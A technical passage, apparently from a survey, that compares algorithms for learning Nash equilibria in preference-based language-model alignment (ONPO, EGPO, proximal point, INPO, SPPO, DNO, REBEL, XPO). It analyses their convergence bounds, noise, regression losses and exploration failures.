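*Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (Wu, Viano and colleagues, 2025) extends the optimistic method to conversations in which a judge compares the two sides after every turn. Reaching accuracy ε over H turns takes a number of updates proportional to H⁴/ε² with the paper's plain method and to H/ε with the optimistic one. Both figures leave out a logarithmic factor that depends on the reference policy's rarest behaviour. The guarantee again assumes exact updates and covers an average, this time of how often the policies visit each state and choose each answer. In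 simulations on small grid worlds, the optimistic method came very close to equilibrium after 100 updates, while the plain method needed 2,000.

### When the final policy converges too

ONPO's exact update is the same as optimistic multiplicative weights, which *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* analyses in more detail. The paper proves that the final policy converges to an equilibrium of the game without a penalty. After a burn-in, the KL divergence shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. The step size must be below 1 if some response always beats another, and can be larger if all preferences are milder. The theorem also requires an equilibrium with full support, meaning one that gives every response positive probability.

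The burn-in period is needed because a policy can settle on the wrong set of responses. Suppose it concentrates on a few responses that are nearly in equilibrium with one another, while a response outside the set beats them all. That response's probability grows exponentially, but it may start extremely small. For example, a text of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.1, starts at 10^−100. If it wins 60% of the time and η is ½, its log-probability rises by about 0.05 a round, so it needs about 4,600 rounds to become common.

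Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues proved a similar result in 2020 for games with a single equilibrium. Their burn-in bound includes the factor N^(4/p), where N is the number of responses and p is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. This factor is 3^12, or about 530,000, for the symmetric cycle and 3^28, or about 23 trillion, for the lopsided cycle. The newer bound replaces it with powers of N and 1/p, including N² and 1/p⁶. That is a great improvement for small games, but the product of those two factors alone is at least N⁸ because p can't exceed 1/N. ONPO's bound for the average policy grows only with log N.

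Full support seems implausible for text, because it implies that every response ties exactly with every equilibrium policy, as all three responses did in the lopsided cycle. Adding a blank answer that loses to everything breaks the condition. A Condorcet winner also breaks it, since the only equilibrium then always gives that response.

Even without bad answers, full support would be rare in a large game. Suppose we draw every margin independently, with either side equally likely to win. A full-support equilibrium needs positive weights that make every response tie. When N is even, such weights almost never exist. When N is odd, almost always exactly one set of weights makes every response tie, up to scaling, but some of the weights may be negative. Reversing all of one response's results flips the sign of its weight, and the resulting game is just as probable as the original, so every pattern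 of signs is equally likely. The probability that all the signs agree is therefore 1/2^(N−1). For three responses this is 25%, which is also the probability of a cycle when coin flips decide each comparison. For 101 responses it is less than one in 10^30.

Wei and colleagues' requirement of a single equilibrium fails for a different reason. If the judge treats two paraphrases of an equilibrium response alike, moving probability between them produces another equilibrium. Text contains both paraphrases and nonsense, so it is unlikely to satisfy either theorem's condition. The algorithm may still drive the weight of bad responses towards zero. But Yang Cai and colleagues showed in 2024 that its last iterate can converge arbitrarily slowly, even when each player has only two actions, so no fast rate can hold uniformly over all zero-sum games.

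*Unregularized Linear Convergence* tests the method only in simulation, on preference matrices with 10 or 100 responses, most of them built to have a full-support equilibrium. Optimistic multiplicative weights converged as predicted on the small games, but the implementation of ONPO failed to converge even after an extensive search for good settings. Since the exact updates are identical, the failure must come from how the code approximated them. In each update, ONPO's code took ten gradient steps on a separate fitting problem, whereas the other method took a gradient step directly. The paper suggests that ten steps were too few.

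### Taking a trial step first

An extragradient method measures the next opponent's payoffs instead of predicting them. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, apply this to the game with a KL penalty. Each round has two parts:

π_{t+½}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η P(y ≻ π_t))

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η P(y ≻ π_{t+½}))

The first line is an ordinary mirror-descent update. The algorithm then returns to π_t and repeats the update with the trial policy π_{t+½} as the opponent. Every round therefore requires two sets of win rates.

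In the symmetric cycle, the extra work pays off most when the penalty is weak. The table shows how many rounds it takes to shrink a small deviation a thousandfold, from the same kind of calculation as before:

| β | Mirror descent, near its best step | Extragradient, η = 1 | Sets of win rates, extragradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 120 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 11,500 | 137 | 274 |
| 0 | Never | 174 | 348 |

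Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations with exact updates. EGPO's advantage was greatest at β = 0.01, the weakest penalty they tried, while at larger values mirror descent was about as fast.

The theorem is much weaker than these figures suggest. It guarantees that KL(π*‖π_t) falls by a factor of 1 − ηβ per round, but only if

η ≤ 1/(β + 2N + 1)

With three responses and β = 0.1, EGPO's largest permitted step is 0.14, which guarantees that the divergence falls by 1.4% a round. Nan and colleagues' theorem for plain mirror descent guarantees a 3.8% fall at the same β, whatever the number of responses. With 1,000 responses, EGPO's bound guarantees a reduction in divergence from 10 to 0.005 after about 152,000 rounds, compared with 194 for plain mirror descent.

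The dependence on N probably comes from the proof. EGPO simplifies an algorithm by Shicong Cen and colleagues, who proved in 2021 that exact updates converge at a rate nearly independent of the number of actions. With a step size that does not shrink with N or β, the number of rounds grows like 1/β, compared with 1/β² in Nan and colleagues' bound.

A weak penalty can also be used to approximate the equilibrium of the unpenalised game. Zhou and colleagues set β = ε/(4 log N) and prove that the final policy has an unpenalised duality gap of at most ε after about 1/(ηε) rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. They describe this as 1/ε, but the limit on η adds a factor of N. The result also assumes that π_ref is uniform over all responses, which for text would mean starting from a model whose output is almost all gibberish.

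Extragradient steps are also awkward to run on a large network. The program has to save the weights, take the trial step, generate fresh responses for the opponent, restore the weights and then take the real step. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) left EGPO out of their language-model comparison because they estimated that each configuration would take around 1,000 GPU-hours. They attributed this to the existing code, which repeatedly unloads and reloads the optimiser's state, so a better implementation might need far fewer.

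### Solving a sequence of easier games

The ideal would be to update against the policy that results from the update. This is the proximal-point method. Starting from π_k, it finds the equilibrium π_{k+1} of the game

J(π1, π2) − (1/η) KL(π1‖π_k) + (1/η) KL(π2‖π_k)

The extra terms keep both players close to π_k. Together with the original penalty, they act like a single penalty with coefficient λ = β + 1/η, centred on a geometric mixture of π_ref and π_k. (Tiapkin and colleagues write η for what is ηβ here.)

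The stronger penalty makes each subgame much easier to solve. Repeatedly switching to the softened best reply converges from any starting point when the KL coefficient is above ½, and at η = 1 the coefficient is above 1. Starting from π_k, one such reply is a mirror-descent update with step size 1/λ, and two replies make an extragradient round. Continuing until the policy stops changing gives the exact proximal step. Nash Mirror Prox, the method in the first version of Tiapkin and colleagues' paper, used two replies per round. The later version allows any solver that gets close enough to the exact step.

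If a solver leaves a residual of at most ε in every subgame, Tiapkin and colleagues prove that

KL(π*‖π_k) ≤ (1 + ηβ/2)^(−k) KL(π*‖π_0) + 2ε/β²

The residual measures the gradient's squared distance from zero. At β = 0.1 and η = 1, reducing the divergence from 10 to 0.005 takes 156 exact proximal steps. At β = 0.01, reducing it from 100 to 0.005 takes about 2,000. With around ten inner replies per step, that is about 20,000 updates, close to the 25,000 that plain mirror descent needs by its own bound. A larger η reduces the number of outer steps but makes the subgames harder, because it weakens the extra penalty. The residual also matters more when the penalty is weak. At β = 0.01, the last term is 20,000ε.

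Their practical version, Nash Prox, takes one gradient step at a time instead of solving each subgame completely. The centre of the extra penalty, called the target policy, is a moving average of the network's past weights, so the developer has to keep a target model as well as the reference model. Tiapkin and colleagues trained only a small adapter on top of a frozen network, which should reduce the extra memory because all the copies can share the frozen part.

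Methods that use a KL penalty can also reach the unpenalised equilibrium if they update the reference policy. Yixin Liu and colleagues' COMAL (2024) solves a game with a KL penalty, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats. Mingzhi Wang and colleagues' Magnetic Preference Optimization (2024) also updates its reference periodically. In the symmetric cycle with a penalty coefficient of 0.1, solving each penalised game exactly shrinks a small deviation from equilibrium to about a third of its size, so seven games reduce it a thousandfold. If each game takes 120 plain mirror-descent updates, the total is 840, compared with 144 for the optimistic method.

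COMAL is proven to converge eventually, but the proof gives no rate. Zhou and colleagues list Magnetic Preference Optimization as converging to the unpenalised equilibrium only asymptotically, while *Unregularized Linear Convergence* says it reaches a gap of ε in about 1/ε² rounds. Both methods also let the policy move away from the original model, which is a drawback if the preference model is reliable only near the text it was trained on.

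The table compares these methods. "Updates" counts the fits or gradient steps in each round, with the number of new sets of win rates in brackets.

| Method | Guarantee for exact updates | Dependence on β | Policy covered | Updates per round | Other models needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent (Nan and colleagues) | KL × (1 − ηβ) per round | Rounds grow as 1/β² | Final | 1 (1) | Reference, current opponent |
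| ONPO | Gap ≤ 4D/T when D > 1 | No penalty | Average | 2 (1) | Auxiliary policy |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Linear after burn-in, with full support | No penalty | Final | 2 (1) | Previous opponent or its responses |
| EGPO | KL × (1 − ηβ) per round | Rounds grow as N/β | Final | 2 (2) | Reference, trial policy |
| Proximal point | KL ÷ (1 + ηβ/2) per outer step | Outer steps grow as 1/(ηβ) | Final | One subgame | Reference, target |
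| COMAL | Converges, no rate | Moving reference removes the penalty | Final | One subgame | Moving reference |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization, fixed reference | KL ÷ (1 + ηβ) per round | Rounds grow as 1/(ηβ) | Final | 1 (1) | Reference |

### What noise does to the faster rates

All the guarantees in the table assume exact win rates, but a learner has to estimate them from samples. Zhang and colleagues point out that estimating a single response's win rate to within 0.1 takes more than 100 comparisons.

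Noise undoes the cancellation behind ONPO's faster rate. Two estimates of the same win rate differ by chance even if the opponent hasn't changed. This difference increases the middle term in the regret bound, but not the negative term that is meant to cancel it. With n comparisons per response in each round, the squared error is of order 1/n, which adds a term of order ηT/n to the bound. To keep the total regret constant, n has to grow in proportion to T. Reaching a gap of ε then takes about 1/ε rounds but 1/ε² comparisons per response in total, the same power of ε as without optimism.

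Zhou and colleagues prove a bound for noisy updates directly. If the errors are independent, average zero and have variance of at most σ² (more exactly, sub-Gaussian tails with that parameter), the expected divergence still shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηβ per round, but only down to a floor of

4σ² log(3N)/β

The variance σ² of a binary label is at most ¼, and averaging n labels divides it by n. With three responses, β = 0.1 and one label for each estimate, the floor is about 22, while the divergence from a uniform starting policy can't exceed 1.1. Lowering the floor to 0.005 takes about 4,400 labels for each response in each half of a round. The other term in the bound takes about 380 rounds to fall to the same level, so the total is about 10 million labels.

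The bound is probably pessimistic, because its floor does not fall with the step size, even though smaller steps should reduce the effect of noise by averaging it over more rounds. Still, the contrast with a learner that stores its labels is striking. With 10,000 labels for each of the three pairs, that learner could estimate every preference to within about 0.01, then solve the estimated game without any more labels.

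Tiapkin and colleagues also analyse noisy gradients, and allow the policy to be a parameterised model instead of a table of probabilities. They start from self-play policy gradient, which they show is equivalent to self-play IPO, the method Ye and colleagues used in place of the oracle. With exact gradients, the shortfall shrinks by a constant factor per step if β is large enough. With noisy gradients, the batch size has to grow with the number of steps, because the opponent's best reply changes whenever the policy changes.

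For a single prompt and one parameter per response, reaching a shortfall of ε takes about 1/ε steps and 1/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. With many prompts and a more general model, the bounds rise to 1/ε² steps and 1/ε⁴ comparisons. Reducing the shortfall from 0.05 to 0.005 would then take 10,000 times as many comparisons. Adding proximal steps removes the requirement that β be large, but the powers of ε stay the same.

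These results require that a small gradient implies a small shortfall, apart from an error due to the model's limited flexibility. Tiapkin and colleagues verify this for tables of probabilities and for certain well-behaved families of models, but not for the neural networks that developers train.

The faster methods are therefore most useful once a developer has fitted a preference model that takes little compute to query. Repeated queries then use compute instead of human labels. A model that returns probabilities also removes the noise of individual labels, though the responses sampled from the opponent still vary.

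## How does regression turn these updates into training steps?

Each method above defines the next policy with a formula that includes a normalising sum over all possible texts, which no computer can evaluate. Regression avoids this sum by training the network on sampled responses until its log-probabilities for them fit the formula as closely as possible.

Bandit theorists use "reduction to regression" in another sense, to describe a learner that chooses which comparisons to request using only the predictions of one fitted function, instead of searching through all the functions still consistent with the data. This helps with the statistical problem of collecting the right labels. Fitting a policy update instead helps with the computational problem of finding the equilibrium.

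### From an update to a loss

The mirror-descent update is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η p(y)), where p(y) = P(y ≻ π_t)

Dividing the probability of one response by that of another cancels the normalising constant. Zhang and colleagues use this in INPO. They borrow the idea from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used 2023 method by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. For any candidate policy π, let

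g(y) = log π(y) − (1 − ηβ) log π_t(y) − ηβ log π_ref(y)

h(y, y′) = g(y) − g(y′)

The exact update is the only policy that satisfies h(y, y′) = η[p(y) − p(y′)] for every pair, because probabilities that sum to one are determined by their ratios.

The left-hand side is easy to compute, since a language model's log-probability for a given text is the sum of its log-probabilities for the tokens. A developer who knew the win rates could therefore find the update by least squares, minimising the average of

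(h(y, y′) − η[p(y) − p(y′)])²

INPO replaces the unknown win rates with a single label. It draws y and y′ independently from π_t and has the judge compare them. Let z be +1 if y wins and −1 if it loses. The loss is the average of

(z · h(y, y′) − η/2)²

Since z · h is the value of h with the preferred response listed first, training regresses the preferred-over-rejected log-ratio onto the constant η/2. This loss has the same minimiser as the loss with the true win rates.

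1. Expand both squares. Each contains the average of h², and any terms without π don't affect the minimiser. The remaining cross-term is −2η E[h(y, y′)(p(y) − p(y′))] in the first loss and −η E[z h(y, y′)] in the second.
2. Swapping y and y′ flips the sign of z, so E[z h(y, y′)] = 2E[z g(y)]. For a given y, averaging z over opponents from π_t gives 2p(y) − 1. The second cross-term is therefore −4η E[(p(y) − ½) g(y)].
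3. In the first loss, y and y′ are independent draws from the same policy, so E[h(y, y′)(p(y) − p(y′))] is twice the covariance of g and p. A policy ties with itself, so p averages one half, and the covariance is E[(p(y) − ½) g(y)]. The first cross-term is also −4η E[(p(y) − ½) g(y)].

The targets set by the labels are correct only on average. If two responses have win rates of 0.55 and 0.45, the correct value of h is 0.1η, but each label sets a target of plus or minus 0.5η. It takes about 100 labels to reduce the standard error to 0.05η. INPO therefore still has to average out the noise, but the network can do some of the averaging across similar pairs, including pairs from different prompts.

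The loss also doesn't fall to zero when the fit is perfect. In the symmetric cycle, suppose both π_t and π_ref are uniform. The labels set a target of η/2 for A over B, for B over C and for C over A, but log-ratios around a cycle must add up to zero. The best fit leaves all three log-ratios at zero, which is correct because the responses have equal win rates. The loss then stays at η²/4. In general, the minimum loss depends on the unknown win rates, so a developer can't tell from the training loss how far the network is from the exact update.

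At the full step, η = 1/β, the current policy drops out of h and the target becomes 1/(2β). This gives the self-play IPO loss that Ye and colleagues used, with responses drawn from a frozen policy.

### Why the pairs must come from the current policy

The labels don't specify an opponent, so the sampling in step 2 alone determines it. If both responses come from some other policy μ, the same calculation holds with μ in place of π_t, and the network learns win rates against μ.

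In the lopsided cycle, suppose the current policy answers C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each. The win rates against it are 0.46 for A and 0.62 for B, so the exact update lowers A relative to B, with h(A, B) = −0.16η. If the training pairs come from an older, uniform policy, the win rates are 0.60 and 0.43, and the fitted update wrongly raises A relative to B, with h(A, B) = +0.17η. Collecting more labels doesn't correct this error. Nan and colleagues modify the loss to allow pairs from other policies.

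INPO's experiments don't sample responses the way its proof assumes. Zhang and colleagues draw eight responses to each prompt and run a knockout tournament. Four comparisons split the eight into winners and losers, three more find the best of the winners, and another three find the worst of the losers. A final comparison checks whether the best beats the worst, and the pair is discarded if it doesn't. This takes 11 comparisons per prompt and gives the network at most one pair to train on.

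Choosing extreme pairs leaves middle-ranked responses almost untrained. If a policy gives three kinds of response equally often and the judge always ranks them in the same order, 92% of the training pairs match the best kind with the worst. Small margins can also turn into large updates. When Zhang and colleagues use a reward model as the judge, they pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one and set the target to η/2, however much the scores differ. If the policy gives only two responses and one would win 60% of comparisons with the other, the training target is five times the exact value of h, which is 0.1η.

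### Three other ways to fit the update

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), which Yue Wu and colleagues published in 2024, estimates win rates directly. (It is distinct from SPO, Swamy and colleagues' algorithm.) It addresses the game without a KL penalty and fits one response at a time. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on ONPO, write the loss as the average over responses from π_t of

(log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η[p̂(y) − ½])²

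where p̂(y) is an estimated win rate. With K responses to a prompt, the developer can compare every pair and give each response the share of the others it beats. For K = 8 this takes 28 comparisons, against INPO's 11. Each estimate then rests on seven comparisons, with a standard error of up to 0.19 if every comparison returns a single label.

The normalising constant also doesn't cancel when the loss fits single responses. SPPO's loss treats the constant's logarithm as η/2, which is exact only if every response ties with the current policy. Otherwise all the targets are too high by the same amount. For the lopsided cycle with a uniform current policy, the error is negligible at η = 1, where the target probabilities add up to 1.003. At η = 200, the step size in INPO's experiments, A's target probability would be about 160 million. A long text starts with a tiny probability, so its target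 can still be a valid probability at this step size, but the error pushes up the probability of every sampled response.

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), by Rosset and colleagues, fits the same penalty-free update with a cross-entropy loss on pairs. The prediction is

σ( (1/η)[log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_t(y′))] )

and the target is σ(p(y) − p(y′)). The two are equal for every pair exactly when π is the mirror-descent update. Because the loss contains the win rates explicitly, the training pairs can come from any source, including a stronger model. The win rates themselves must still be against the current policy, and estimating them takes comparisons with its responses.

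The practical version of DNO draws K responses from the current policy, adds one from GPT-4, and estimates each response's win rate against the others, so GPT-4 is also one of the opponents. It keeps only pairs with a large margin and trains on them with the DPO loss, which treats the target as 1. The theoretical target is at most σ(1), or about 0.73, because win rates differ by at most one. Rosset and colleagues argue that rescaling η and using only large margins reduces the mismatch. But with a target of 1, the loss on a pair keeps falling as the log-ratio grows. If the labels don't conflict, there is no finite best fit, and how far the policy moves depends on when training stops, whereas INPO's squared loss has a definite target.

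Rosset and colleagues also correctly claim monotonic improvement: each exact update beats the previous policy, with a win rate against π_t of at least one half plus KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t)/η. This doesn't guarantee that the policy moves closer to equilibrium. In the symmetric cycle, each new policy beats the last even as the policies spiral away from equilibrium.

Zhaolin Gao and colleagues' REBEL (2024) regresses the difference in rewards between two responses. It chooses π to minimise the average of

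( (1/η)[log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_t(y′))] − [r(y) − r(y′)] )²

With a reward model, the developer needs two responses and two scores per prompt, and no comparisons. In a preference game, win rates against π_t replace r, so the developer has to estimate them, as in SPPO or DNO.

| Method | Regression target | Responses per prompt | Preference queries per prompt | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
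| INPO | Observed label, as ±η/2 | 2 in theory, 8 in the experiments | 1 in theory, 11 in the experiments | Covers exact updates |
| SPPO | Estimated win rate minus ½ | K | K(K − 1)/2 (28 for K = 8) | Covers exact updates |
| DNO | Difference in win rates | K plus one from GPT-4, in the practical version | Up to K(K + 1)/2 (36 for K = 8) | Bounds one round's fitting error |
| REBEL | Difference in rewards or win rates | 2 | None with a reward model, otherwise enough to estimate two win rates | Bounds the average shortfall, given the fitting error |

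An optimistic method needs a second fit in each round, but not a second set of labels. In ONPO, Zhang and colleagues first fit the auxiliary policy π′_{t+1}, starting from π′_t, and then fit the next policy to be played, starting from π′_{t+1}. Both fits use the target η/2 and the same labelled pairs. The pairs suit both fits because they come from π_t, and both updates use win rates against π_t. Any error in the auxiliary policy carries over into the policy ONPO plays and into every later auxiliary policy.

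### How much error one fit leaves

DNO's theorem bounds the error of a single round. Suppose the network can represent the exact update and the developer trains on N pairs from two sampling policies μ1 and μ2. The squared total variation distance between the learned policy and the exact update, averaged over prompts, is then at most of order

C · R_max² · log(|Π|/δ) / N

with probability at least 1 − δ. |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and R_max is a constant from the theorem's boundedness assumption. The coefficient C compares two average squared errors in the fitted log-ratios. The numerator averages over pairs with one response from the exact update and one from the learned policy, and the denominator averages over the training pairs. C is large when the network fits the training pairs well but makes big mistakes on the responses the new policy will give.

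In the worst case, C is as large as the maximum over responses of

π*_{t+1}(y) π_{t+1}(y) / (μ1(y) μ2(y))

where π*_{t+1} is the exact update and π_{t+1} the learned policy. Without a KL penalty, an exact update multiplies a response's probability by at most e^η. If the learned policy obeys the same limit and both training responses come from π_t, C is at most e^(2η). This is 1.5 for a step of 0.2, 7.4 for a step of 1, and 22,000 for a step of 5. Small steps are therefore much easier to learn from the current policy's responses. Rosset and colleagues expect C to be far below the worst case in practice, because fine-tuning doesn't change a language model's behaviour very much.

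They also observe that learning a reward model calls for different data from fitting an update. For the reward model, earlier theory favours drawing the two responses from distinct policies, as Ye and colleagues' enhancer does. Fitting an update works best when both responses come from near the current policy, so one batch of labels may not serve both purposes well.

### How errors build up over rounds

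Rosset and colleagues expect the errors from different rounds to add to the final bound, but do not prove this. Zhang and colleagues leave INPO's finite-sample analysis to future work. The regret argument for mirror descent shows what such a proof would need.

Without a penalty, let e_t be the average of log(π*_{t+1}(y)/π_{t+1}(y)) over the responses of a competing policy. This is how much further the competitor is from the learned policy, in KL divergence, than from the exact update. Carrying e_t through the usual proof gives a shortfall for the average policy of at most

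D/(ηT) + η/8 + e/η

where e is the average of e_t over the T rounds. The first two terms are the bound for exact updates. The errors do add up, and dividing by the step size magnifies them. With three responses, 220 rounds and a step of 0.2, the exact updates guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.05, and an average error of just 0.01 doubles that to 0.10.

A smaller shortfall requires much smaller errors. To guarantee a shortfall of at most a with exact updates, the best step size is 4a. The error e must then be at most 4a² to add no more than a. Halving the shortfall therefore takes four times as many rounds, each with a quarter of the error. If the error falls like 1/√N, where N is the number of pairs per round, each round needs 16 times as many pairs, or 64 times as many in total. This estimate is pessimistic because errors with random signs would partly cancel.

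The total variation bound isn't enough for this argument. Suppose the exact update gives a response a probability of 0.01 and the learned policy gives it 0.0001, with the difference spread over other responses. The distance between the two policies is only about 0.01. But for a competitor that always gives that response, e_t is log 100, or 4.6. One such round out of 220 adds 0.10 to the bound. Gao and colleagues handle this in their analysis of REBEL by assuming that the sampling policy covers the competitor's responses. If ε is the mean squared error of each fit, measured in units of reward, the shortfall is at most of order

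1/√T + √(C′ε)

where C′ measures that coverage. The step size no longer appears in the error term because ε is in units of reward. In terms of log-probabilities, an error of √ε in reward is an error of η√ε, so a smaller step still calls for a more accurate fit.

A KL penalty limits the build-up of errors because it makes each round shrink the errors left by earlier ones, which doesn't happen without the penalty. At β = 0.1 and the largest step that Nan and colleagues' theorem allows, an old error halves in about 18 rounds.

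### When least squares is hard

Whether the fit is tractable depends on the policies. If log π(y) is linear in known features, apart from the normalising constant, then h is linear in the parameters and INPO's loss is an ordinary least-squares problem, which standard software can solve exactly.

Other classes are intractable in the worst case. In the late 1980s, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed that deciding whether a neural network with only three units can fit given examples is NP-complete. In 1995, Balas Natarajan proved that finding the sparsest linear model that fits data to a given accuracy is NP-hard. Limits on matrix rank, such as the one in Lee and colleagues' bilinear model, cause similar computational difficulty.

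These results are a weak objection in practice because large networks usually fit well. A more relevant worry is that the guarantees assume the network can represent every exact update. If it can't, some error remains no matter how many pairs the developer collects, and that error may be in the same direction every round.

### Using regression to explore

An online learner must also choose which comparisons to request. Many algorithms with guarantees keep a confidence set, which contains every function that fits the data almost as well as the best one. They search this set for the option that has the largest potential gain or is the most informative. Ye and colleagues' enhancer relies on such a search, which is much harder for neural networks than fitting one function.

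In 2020 Dylan Foster and Alexander Rakhlin showed that contextual bandits don't need the search. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a context, chooses one of A actions, and observes a noisy reward for that action alone. Their algorithm, SquareCB, assumes an online regression oracle, which predicts the reward of each action and updates after every observation. If b is the action with the highest predicted reward f̂, SquareCB plays every other action a with probability

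1 / (A + γ[f̂(b) − f̂(a)])

and gives b the rest. This rule, called inverse-gap weighting, goes back to work by Naoki Abe and Philip Long in 1999. With predicted rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 and γ = 20, the probabilities are 0.69, 0.20 and 0.11. A larger γ means less exploration.

The rule works because the learner tries every action often enough to expose an important mistake. In each round, the expected regret is at most of order A/γ plus γ times the squared prediction error on the action played. Let R be the oracle's total squared error beyond that of the best function in its class. Over T rounds the bound is AT/γ + γR, and the best γ gives regret of order

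√(A T R)

For a finite class of functions, R can be as small as the logarithm of the number of functions. The regret then has the best possible dependence on A and T, but √A is far too large when the actions are all possible texts. If the learner chooses among 64 sampled responses in each of 60,000 rounds, with a million candidate functions, the bound is about 0.12 per round, ignoring constants. In 2022, Yinglun Zhu and colleagues showed that when rewards are linear in known features, the number of features can replace A in the bound. Their algorithm also needs an oracle that finds the best action, which for text would again mean searching over all responses.

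### The equilibrium that remains

Aadirupa Saha and Akshay Krishnamurthy extended the approach to contextual dueling bandits in 2022, answering a question that Dudík and colleagues had left open. The regression oracle now predicts P̂(i ≻ j) for every pair of K actions, and the learner draws both actions from one distribution p. Up to constants, p must satisfy the following for every action i:

P̂(i ≻ p) − ½ + 1/(γ p_i) ≤ K/γ

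Any action that p rarely plays has a large third term, so it must lose to p by a clear margin in the estimated game. The guarantee then follows in three steps.

1. The true margin of any action i over p is its estimated margin plus the prediction error for i against p.
2. That error is at most 1/(γ p_i) plus γ/4 times the average squared error over pairs drawn from p. The second part is what the regression oracle controls, because the learner's comparisons are exactly such pairs.
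3. By the condition on p, the estimated margin and 1/(γ p_i) together are at most K/γ. No opponent therefore beats p by more than K/γ plus the squared-error term.

Summing over rounds and choosing γ gives regret of order √(K T R), the same form as SquareCB's. Saha and Krishnamurthy call this best-response regret, and Lee and colleagues note that it compares both of the learner's actions with the same competitor in each round.

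Finding p is a small minimax problem. If the condition holds with equality for every action, rearranging it gives

p_i = 1 / (K + γ[½ − P̂(i ≻ p)])

This is inverse-gap weighting again, except that the gap is how badly action i loses to p. In SquareCB, the learner can compute the gaps directly from the predictions, but here they depend on p, so the learner has to solve for p. The fixed-point formula for a Nash policy is similar, with the policy on both sides. This p is the equilibrium of the estimated game with a different penalty, (K/γ) KL(u‖p), where u is the uniform distribution.

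If the learner has estimated the lopsided cycle correctly and γ is 100, the solution gives A a weight of 0.37, B 0.13 and C 0.50. The best opponent, C, beats it 51% of the time. As γ grows, the weights approach the equilibrium of 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7.

A regression oracle therefore removes the need for a confidence set, but not the need to compute an equilibrium. With 64 sampled responses, Saha and Krishnamurthy's minimax problem is small and convex, and a computer can solve it quickly once it has the 2,016 predicted preferences. Solving it over all possible texts would require a Nash oracle.

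## Do the replacements keep the guarantees of online learning?

Mirror descent fitted by regression needs no Nash oracle, but its convergence theorems assume that the win rates are known. An online learner has only the comparisons it collects, and in a method such as INPO these depend on the current policy. If that policy never produces a certain good response, the learner can't find out from the labels that the response is good. Nan and colleagues prove that this can stall INPO for a number of labels that grows exponentially in 1/β. They also propose a modification, ENPO, which avoids the exponential growth without a Nash oracle but needs a different search that may be just as hard.

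### A good response that never comes up

Their example has one prompt and three responses. A always beats B, B always beats C, and A ties with C. The reference policy almost always answers B and gives A and C probability ε = e^(−1/(4β)) each.

INPO starts from π_ref and draws both responses in a pair from the current policy. As long as every draw is B, each label compares B with itself. The log-ratio that INPO fits is then zero for every policy, so every policy has the same loss, η²/4. In the proof, the learner can therefore keep π_ref. Gradient training would also keep π_ref, because the gradient is zero.

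A pair contains A or C with probability of at most 4ε. With n pairs per round, the learner therefore still has π_ref after T rounds with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ e^(1/(4β))

At β = 0.01, the exponential term is e^25, or about 72 billion. With δ = 0.1, n(T + 1) can be as large as 1.8 billion, so there is at least a 90% chance that the learner learns nothing from 1.8 billion comparisons.

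Staying at π_ref is a serious failure in this game. An opponent who always answers A wins almost every comparison and incurs a penalty of β log(1/ε), which is exactly ¼. Its payoff is about ¾, so π_ref has a duality gap of about ½ however small β is. The proof uses a weaker lower bound, 2β KL(π_ref‖π*), which is about 0.09 at β = 0.01. Solving the fixed-point formula at β = 0.01 gives a Nash policy that answers A 78% of the time, C 21% and B 1%. If the learner knew the win rates, Nan and colleagues' convergence bound guarantees that about 21,000 exact updates would bring it within a KL divergence of 0.005 of that policy.

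| β | Probability of A under π_ref | Pairs that may teach nothing (δ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 3 |
| 0.02 | 4 in a million | 6,700 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 72 billion | 1.8 billion |

The exponential growth comes from the example, which makes A rarer as β falls. For a fixed model and prompt, lowering β shrinks the penalty for giving rare responses, so rarer responses become worth finding, but a given good response is no harder to find than before.

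Probability changes by a factor of e²⁵ occur in practice, as in the reward-based training that Ye and colleagues cite. But that training could make such a change gradually, through responses that were each a little better and a little less typical than the last. The example has no intermediate responses between B and A. It also rules out generalisation, whereas a network that learns from comparisons of different texts may raise the probability of good texts it has never sampled.

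Wu and colleagues left open whether greedy sampling needs the exponential factor in its bound. The example suggests that some exponential factor is unavoidable in the worst case. Greedy sampling also starts by comparing B with itself, and those comparisons are consistent with B being unbeatable. If the class of preference functions includes that possibility, the learner can get stuck in the same way.

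### Exploring with a reward, and without one

Tengyang Xie and colleagues found the same weakness in online DPO under the Bradley-Terry model, and Nan and colleagues adapted the example from Xie's group. The adaptation was harder because the policy class must contain the whole path that exact mirror descent would follow from π_ref. At β = 0.01, the class needs about 271,000 policies.

Xie and colleagues' remedy, Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO, 2025), adds one term to the DPO loss. In each round the learner draws y from its current policy and y′ from π_ref, gets a label, and minimises

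DPO loss + α Σ log π(y′)

where the sum covers all the responses drawn from π_ref so far and α is a positive constant. Minimising the extra term lowers the probability of those responses. Suppose that A has the highest score in a Bradley-Terry version of the example. Comparisons of B with itself still don't affect the DPO loss, but the extra term now favours policies that answer B less often. The learner soon tries A or C, and the labels show whether the change was an improvement. Theorists call this optimism, because the learner treats untested responses as good until the data say otherwise. According to Nan and colleagues, it removes the exponential dependence on 1/β.

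Optimism relies on each response having a fixed value. Under Bradley-Terry, a policy trained with DPO also encodes a reward, since β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) equals the reward plus a constant. In a preference game, a policy is judged by its result against the strongest opponent, so the learner has to test it against responses that it should never output. Nan and colleagues cite earlier work on games in which simple optimism wastes samples on strategically irrelevant situations.

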